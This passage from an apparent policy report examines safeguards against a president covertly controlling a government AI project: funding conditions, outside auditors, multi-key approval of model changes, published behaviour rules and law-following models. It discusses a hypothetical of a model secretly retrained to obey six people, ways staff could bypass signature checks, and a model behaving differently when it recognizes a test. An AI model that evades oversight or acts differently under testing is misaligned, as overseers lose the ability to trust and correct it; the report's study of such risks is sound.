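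Civilian control also does not require the order that this president signed. He could have made the model obey whoever lawfully holds certain offices, kept its ability to refuse criminal orders, and told the intelligence committees. Instead he named six people, who would keep their control after leaving office unless a successor discovered the arrangement and had the model retrained. The order also hid its terms from the next president, which an order meant to protect the presidency from a rebellious officer would not need to do.

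The constitutional checks also depend on information. Congress cannot cut off money for a project it does not know about, although it can refuse in advance to fund any project that keeps its committees out. A court needs someone with a reason to sue, and the people whose messages the model reads may never learn that it does. The next election could be more than a year away, and the six could use the model to influence it. An internal watchdog can support these outside checks by telling Congress, the courts and voters where to look.

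Watchdogs also depend on Congress being willing to respond. Atkinson's letter about the Ukraine complaint had an effect because it reached a House committee whose leaders wanted to act on it. If the president's allies controlled both houses, an equally good warning about the AI project might get no response. A late warning might also fail, because by day 50 the six might have gathered enough private information about the committee's members to make them afraid to act.

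## Safeguards that do not rest on an official the president can fire

In the hypothetical AI project, the president got his way by dismissing two people. *Trump v. Slaughter* makes it hard for Congress to forbid such dismissals, so reformers look for rules that deter the president from firing a watchdog or make the firing pointless. *Congress's Anti-Removal Power in Action*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, uses the term "anti-removal power" for such rules, including those in the 2022 law on inspectors general. Torti (2026), in *Justice Gorsuch's Slaughter Opinion is a Direct Threat to Congress*, urged lawmakers to use all the authority they still have over the bureaucracy. That authority is considerable, because Congress creates the agencies and decides how they spend money and reach decisions.

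### Quorums and supermajorities

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. The Service suggests quorum and supermajority rules as ways to limit a president's control of a commission. The National Transportation Safety Board already has a quorum rule. The president's party usually holds three seats on a five-member commission, so a supermajority rule of four votes would require every decision to have the support of at least one member from outside that party.

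Both rules should survive *Slaughter* because the president can still fire whomever he likes. But if he fires the two members from the other party, the remaining three can't reach four votes, so the commission can't act.

A quorum rule deters a president from removing commissioners only if he wants the commission to act. It can also hurt a watchdog, as when Trump disabled the Privacy Board by leaving it without a quorum. The rule would help if the commission had to approve something the president wanted, such as each new version of a government AI model. For the Privacy Board, Congress could instead let the remaining members open inquiries, however few they are.

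A determined president could fill the other party's seats with people who belong to it in name only. He could also order the engineers to install a model without the commission's approval, although they would know they were breaking a statute. The general counsel in the hypothetical had no obvious statute to cite.

These rules can also slow an agency down. One member could hold up an urgent security repair to win an unrelated concession. Congress could allow emergency changes that expire after a few days, but a president might declare one emergency after another.

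### Senate confirmation

Congress could require Senate consent for the director of a government AI project and for the officials who approve changes to its models, even if they are inferior officers. *Slaughter* concerned the removal of officials, so it does not threaten this requirement. But Senate consent can't keep an official in the job, and a president whose party controls the Senate may get almost anyone confirmed.

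A president could avoid Senate confirmation by using acting officials or letting a White House aide make the real decisions. Rules on who may serve temporarily are therefore as important as confirmation. Jack Goldsmith, writing in Lawfare (2025) after the January firings, thought the notice requirement for removing inspectors general was probably unconstitutional but the limits on replacing them were valid. He expected those limits to make it "hard, but not impossible" for Trump to install loyalists.

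POGO's *Former Inspectors General Call on Congress to Pass Overdue Reforms* recommends that presidents explain how each nominee or acting appointee meets the legal qualifications for the post. This would give senators something specific to question and would limit the president's power only slightly.

### Money that lapses

The Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation from Congress, so Congress could make a project's funding expire on a fixed date unless a qualified inspector general is in office or congressional committees have received an audit report. Congress often withholds part of a defense budget until it receives a report. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* describes how Congress used the budget of the Commerce Department's general counsel to make the department hand over records to its inspector general.

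A funding condition shifts the burden of acting from Congress to the president. Today a president can fire a watchdog and wait for Congress to react, which it may never do. Under the condition, he would have to fill the post properly or persuade Congress to pass a new law.

The funding condition is more likely to survive in court if any vacancy triggers it, not just a firing, because judges may see a cutoff triggered by a firing as a penalty for using a constitutional power. Congress's control of money also has limits. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a budget provision that stopped the pay of three named officials, because it punished them without a trial.

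*Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (Newhouse, 2026) reports recommendations from a September panel of former leaders of the Council of the Inspectors General (CIGIE). Mark Greenblatt, one of the inspectors general fired in 2025, discussed how automatic funding cuts can create a perverse incentive. A president who wants to shrink the Education Department might leave its watchdog's post empty so that the department's money lapses. The threat of a cut works better for an AI project, which the president presumably wants to keep.

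The president could still satisfy the condition with a loyal inspector general or an empty report, or pay for the project from another account. Congress could forbid the use of other accounts, and existing law generally bars agencies from accepting unpaid work from a contractor. But the Justice Department, which the president controls, would decide whether to prosecute anyone who broke these rules.

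Jay Lerner, another former inspector general, discussed a dedicated appropriation for CIGIE. This would give the council steadier funding than its members' contributions, but the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) could still hold the money back, because agencies generally can't spend an appropriation until OMB releases it in installments. When OMB refused to release the council's money in 2025, a spokesperson called inspectors general "corrupt, partisan," according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council*. Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025) reported that OMB reversed its decision that November but funded the council only until January 30. Congress would need to order OMB to release the whole sum on a fixed date, and a president might defy that order too.

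### Automatic notice to Congress

An inspector general must already tell Congress when an agency is still withholding records 30 days after its refusal was reported. But the president can replace the person who has to send that notice. René Rocque, the Education Department's acting inspector general, told Congress in 2025 that officials had unreasonably denied or delayed her requests. Trump replaced her less than two weeks later, according to Just Security, and wrote that new leadership would better reflect his administration's "changed priorities."

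Software could send the notice instead. The inspector general's staff would enter each request for records in a shared system, and the system would alert the congressional committees if the records had not arrived by the deadline, even if the president had fired the inspector general. The deadline should be counted from the date of the request, because managers can avoid a formal refusal by saying that they are still reviewing the request.

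A president could order someone to switch off the system. Congress could guard against this by requiring a message every week, even when no request is overdue, so that a missing message would be a warning. It could also make part of the project's funding depend on the messages.

*Slaughter* poses little danger to a duty to report, because such a duty leaves the president free to dismiss anyone. He could still claim a constitutional right to withhold some information from Congress. A notice could reveal a secret investigation or the existence of a secrecy compartment, so it should probably contain only a case number and go to a few cleared members and staff. Those members would then have to ask what the case number meant, and the president's allies on the committee might choose not to ask.

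### An auditor who works for Congress

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) already audits the executive branch from outside it. Congress created the GAO in 1921 because it did not want the executive to audit itself, and gave the new office the work of the Comptroller of the Treasury, whose independence James Madison had defended in 1789. According to Just Security, Woodrow Wilson vetoed an earlier version of the law in 1920 because he thought a president should be able to fire the new auditor. Warren Harding signed the later version the next year.

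GAO's head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. After a commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates, the president appoints the comptroller general with the Senate's consent but can't remove them. Congress can remove the comptroller general by impeachment or, for reasons listed in law, by a joint resolution, which the president may veto.

Just Security suggests moving inspectors general into the legislative branch on this model. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) sets the main limit on their powers there. A 1985 law had let the comptroller general determine spending cuts that the president then had to make. The Supreme Court struck down that arrangement because an official whom Congress can remove "may not be entrusted with executive powers."

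A legislative auditor can read records and report to Congress but can't veto a project. If the inspectors general moved to the legislative branch, they would probably also lose the power to carry guns, execute search warrants and make arrests, so another office would have to take over criminal investigations.

This design should survive *Slaughter* better than any other for-cause protection, because the majority accepted independent agencies that help Congress with its own work. Supporters of the unitary executive theory have less reason to object to an auditor who uses none of the president's power.

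Access is the bigger difficulty. Congress put inspectors general inside agencies partly so they could get records and interview staff easily, and they generally have freer access than outside auditors, according to POGO's *Strengthening Government Watchdogs*. Some can search an agency's computer systems directly, while GAO may have to ask for each file. But working inside an agency does not guarantee access. Joseph Cuffari's office at the Department of Homeland Security lost its access to a database after about ten years.

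GAO can sue for records that an agency withholds, but not over activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or the head of OMB can also block other suits by certifying that disclosure would seriously impair the government's work. A president could use either exception to shut GAO out of an AI project. Congress could remove the exceptions for such a project, but the project's managers might still be able to retrain the model before a lawsuit ended.

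Presidents may test the protection from dismissal as well. In May 2025 Trump fired the Librarian of Congress, who heads an institution that Congress funds as part of the legislative branch. The librarian had no for-cause protection, so the firing is only a partial warning for GAO. A president can also wait for a vacancy, such as the one that arose when Comptroller General Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025.

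### An exception modeled on the Federal Reserve

*Trump v. Cook* shows that the Court will accept for-cause protection inside the government if an agency has a special history. Newhouse's report on the September panel includes an argument for the watchdogs based on *Cook*. Congress might hope to win the same treatment for an AI oversight board by giving it the Federal Reserve's long, staggered terms and funding outside the annual budget.

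Copying the structure would probably not be enough, because AI oversight has no predecessor like the early national banks. Inspectors general can point to an older one, the army inspector general that the Continental Congress established in 1777, but that office was military and predates the Constitution.

Congress can't easily extend the Federal Reserve's protection from removal to AI oversight by assigning the Fed that job, because overseeing AI has little to do with monetary policy. The practical case for independence is stronger than the historical one, since a president has an obvious motive to control the people who examine his own project. If the justices ever accept a good practical reason for independence without an early precedent, they might widen the exception, but it could then cover many other agencies and undo much of *Slaughter*.

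### A Privacy Board for AI

In Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey proposed in April 2024 that Congress create an oversight body for military and intelligence AI, modeled on the Privacy Board. The body would oversee all AI in national security systems, which OMB expressly excluded from its rules for AI that affects people's rights.

Congress could pass a law protecting the new body's members from removal, though the courts have not yet decided whether *Slaughter* allows this for an advisory board. Patel and Toomey made their proposal before Trump dismissed most of the Privacy Board's members, and a president could dismiss the members of a similar board in the same way. Congress could let members stay until the Senate confirms their successors, although a president could dismiss those members too. It could also require the staff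 to send their findings to Congress if the board lacks a quorum.

Critics would probably discount such findings, as they did the Privacy Board's 2026 staff report. A small board would also struggle to oversee thousands of uses of AI, so it would probably need to focus on the most capable models.

### Cleared inspectors inside the project

Inspectors could start work before anyone had something to hide. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors full time at nuclear power plants, where they can observe operations without requesting a visit. Congress could require a secret AI project to admit a fixed number of cleared inspectors before it trains its first model. These inspectors would already have had the briefing that the inspector general in the hypothetical spent his last days in office waiting for.

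Congress would have to decide whom the inspectors worked for. It could create a special inspector general for the project, but the president could dismiss that person too. Such offices have been common in recent decades, though the Congressional Research Service (2026) counts none now operating. Career inspectors appointed by a department head might keep some protection as inferior officers or ordinary civil servants, but the courts are still deciding how much. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reported that in the fall of 2026 an appeals court would consider the firing of two immigration judges. Inspectors employed by GAO would be the hardest for a president to dismiss.

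The president could instead revoke the inspectors' clearances, which would keep them out without firing them. Courts have given presidents wide authority over access to secrets, notably in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Congress could respond by making the project's funding lapse if no inspector has had full access in the previous month. A president would object that this lets Congress choose whom he must trust with his most sensitive program, and a court might agree.

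Inspectors who spend years at one site can also grow too close to the people they inspect. Rotating them would reduce that risk but would give more people access to the secrets.

### Several keys for one model

The project could also require several people to approve any change to a model. Each approved version would carry digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the project's computers would load only versions with enough signatures. If three of five key holders had to sign, nobody could install an altered model alone, and a repair could still go ahead if two of them were absent or refused to sign. The armed forces have a similar rule that nobody may handle nuclear weapons alone.

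A multi-key rule would probably survive *Slaughter* if the president could still dismiss the key holders. He might claim that the rule interferes with his command of the armed forces, but the Constitution also gives Congress power to make rules for those forces.

If all the key holders work in one chain of command, the president could dismiss three and appoint replacements the same day. Spreading the keys among several departments and the contractor would force him to persuade or replace people in different places, any of whom might warn Congress. Congress could not safely give GAO a key, because Congress can remove GAO's head, and under *Bowsher* an official it can remove may not hold a power to block the executive branch. Congress could instead have the system send GAO a copy of each approval and a record of what changed.

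The people who maintain the computers, who normally answer to the project's director, could defeat all of this by disabling the signature check or copying the model to machines without one. Chips that enforce the check would be harder to alter than software, but someone must still decide which keys the chips accept, and that choice should not belong to the director alone. Congress could set the basic rule by statute and leave the details to a technical body, but that body would have considerable power, and the president would want to control its members.

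Separate projects would make the president's task harder still. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended in *AI-Enabled Coups* that militaries buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Running several projects costs more than running one, though, and gives foreign spies more targets.

### Published rules for how models treat orders

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave, including whose instructions take priority in a conflict. Congress could require a government project to do the same, while letting it keep the model's abilities and missions secret. The rules might state that the model obeys the lawful holder of an office rather than a named person, and that no user may give it hidden instructions that override these rules.

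Publication would give an engineer something definite to cite when refusing an order. It would also let the next president see what he was inheriting. *Slaughter* does not affect a publication requirement, though a president might object that publishing the rules would help an enemy find situations in which the model will refuse to act. Congress could allow a secret supplement on the condition that GAO and the intelligence committees receive it.

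A published rule does not prove how a model behaves, because the president in the hypothetical could leave the public document unchanged and train the model to make an exception for six people.

### Models built to refuse unlawful orders

Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that AI agents should refuse to break the law for the people they serve, especially in government. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal starts from the law on human agents. An employee who commits fraud on an employer's orders is still responsible for it, and the law assumes that employees can refuse such orders. An AI agent without a similar duty could give its user the benefits of an assistant who never objects to breaking the law.

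AI models that refuse unlawful orders would respond to the loss of human officials who might refuse them. If thousands of copies of a model did the work of officials, all of them could refuse the same unlawful order. This safeguard would probably survive *Slaughter*, since a model is not an officer whom Congress is protecting from removal. A president might still argue that a tool that can refuse the commander in chief limits his power as much as an official who can.

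The president also has a claim to decide what "unlawful" means. Under Executive Order 14215, his interpretation of the law binds the executive branch, so officials could train the model to treat that interpretation as correct. A model trained that way would have approved the surveillance program that George W. Bush renewed in 2004 over the Justice Department's objection. Congress could instead require the model to follow statutes and court rulings, but courts have never ruled on many secret activities, and where the law is unclear, an unelected engineer has no better claim to interpret it than the president does.

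The law itself may be inadequate. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that acts that are harmless when a person does them may do great damage at the speed and scale of AI. A law that lets an official look up one public record may also let a model collect billions and build a file on every critic. Many crimes also require intent, which is hard to attribute to a machine.

A cautious model might misunderstand a lawful order and refuse it, which could be fatal in battle. One answer is to have the model firmly refuse only a short list of clear and serious crimes, such as helping to cancel an election, and ask for human approval in doubtful cases. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes research on these questions as an emerging field and calls it reckless to simply wait for a solution.

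The main way to get around a law-following model is to retrain it, as the order in the hypothetical required. The model's refusals are therefore only as secure as the rules on who may change it. Testing the model before installation would help, but it might behave differently when it recognizes a test.

### Pending bills and the veto

The most ambitious AI bill before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity," including by overthrowing the US government. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a system for reviewing models (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence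 Act*). This agency, the Department of Artificial Intelligence, would have to approve advanced systems before anyone could deploy them (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

The department would monitor the most capable models and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. An expert advisory board would give it independent scientific advice. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty."

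Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that systems already in use have the traits the bill would ban. This is a serious problem, because the definition also covers any system that someone could easily modify to reach the prohibited level. The bill also leaves a gap if the danger comes from the president, who could dismiss the department's secretary at will. The sponsors' summary applies the ban to any "person or entity" but does not mention federal agencies. The criminal penalties might deter a contractor's engineers, who could face charges under a later administration, but a president could offer them pardons.

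Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, took a different approach in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) describes a testing program in the Energy Department, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers who do not comply. The energy secretary, whom the president can fire, would run the program. According to the bill's text on congress.wiki, the program would also have to develop options for government control of superintelligence, including "potential nationalization." It might therefore lead to the kind of government AI project that would need these safeguards. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee in September 2025.

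A House bill on inspectors general, H.R. 9725, would increase the president's control. It would abolish CIGIE and its Integrity Committee and move the council's functions to OMB, according to CREW. Supporters cited GAO's findings about badly run investigations of inspectors general (Newhouse, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*, 2026). Fifteen former inspectors general opposed the bill in POGO's *Former IGs to Congress*, but the House Oversight Committee approved it in September (American Oversight, *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability*, 2026). GAO's criticisms justify changing how the council handles complaints, but OMB is a poor place to send the work because it answers directly to the president and has already withheld the council's money.

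Any of these bills not enacted before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, which makes the abolition of CIGIE less likely and proposals to strengthen inspectors general more likely to pass. *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs* (Lerner, 2026) described a debate over how to fix the system that was "coming to a head" in November. The September panel's ideas on funding could be a starting point for a new bill.

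Trump could veto the bill. According to Cappelletti, Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight of AI. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted, which would require the votes of many Republicans.

Congress can make a safeguard harder to veto by putting it in a bill the president needs. It passed the 2022 protections for inspectors general as part of the annual defense bill. Trump vetoed an earlier defense bill in December 2020 for other reasons, and Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021. A president may also accept a limit more readily if it begins with his successor. A law that took effect on January 20, 2029, would not limit Trump's own powers, and neither party could be sure whose president it would restrain first. However, any project begun before that date would lack the new safeguards.
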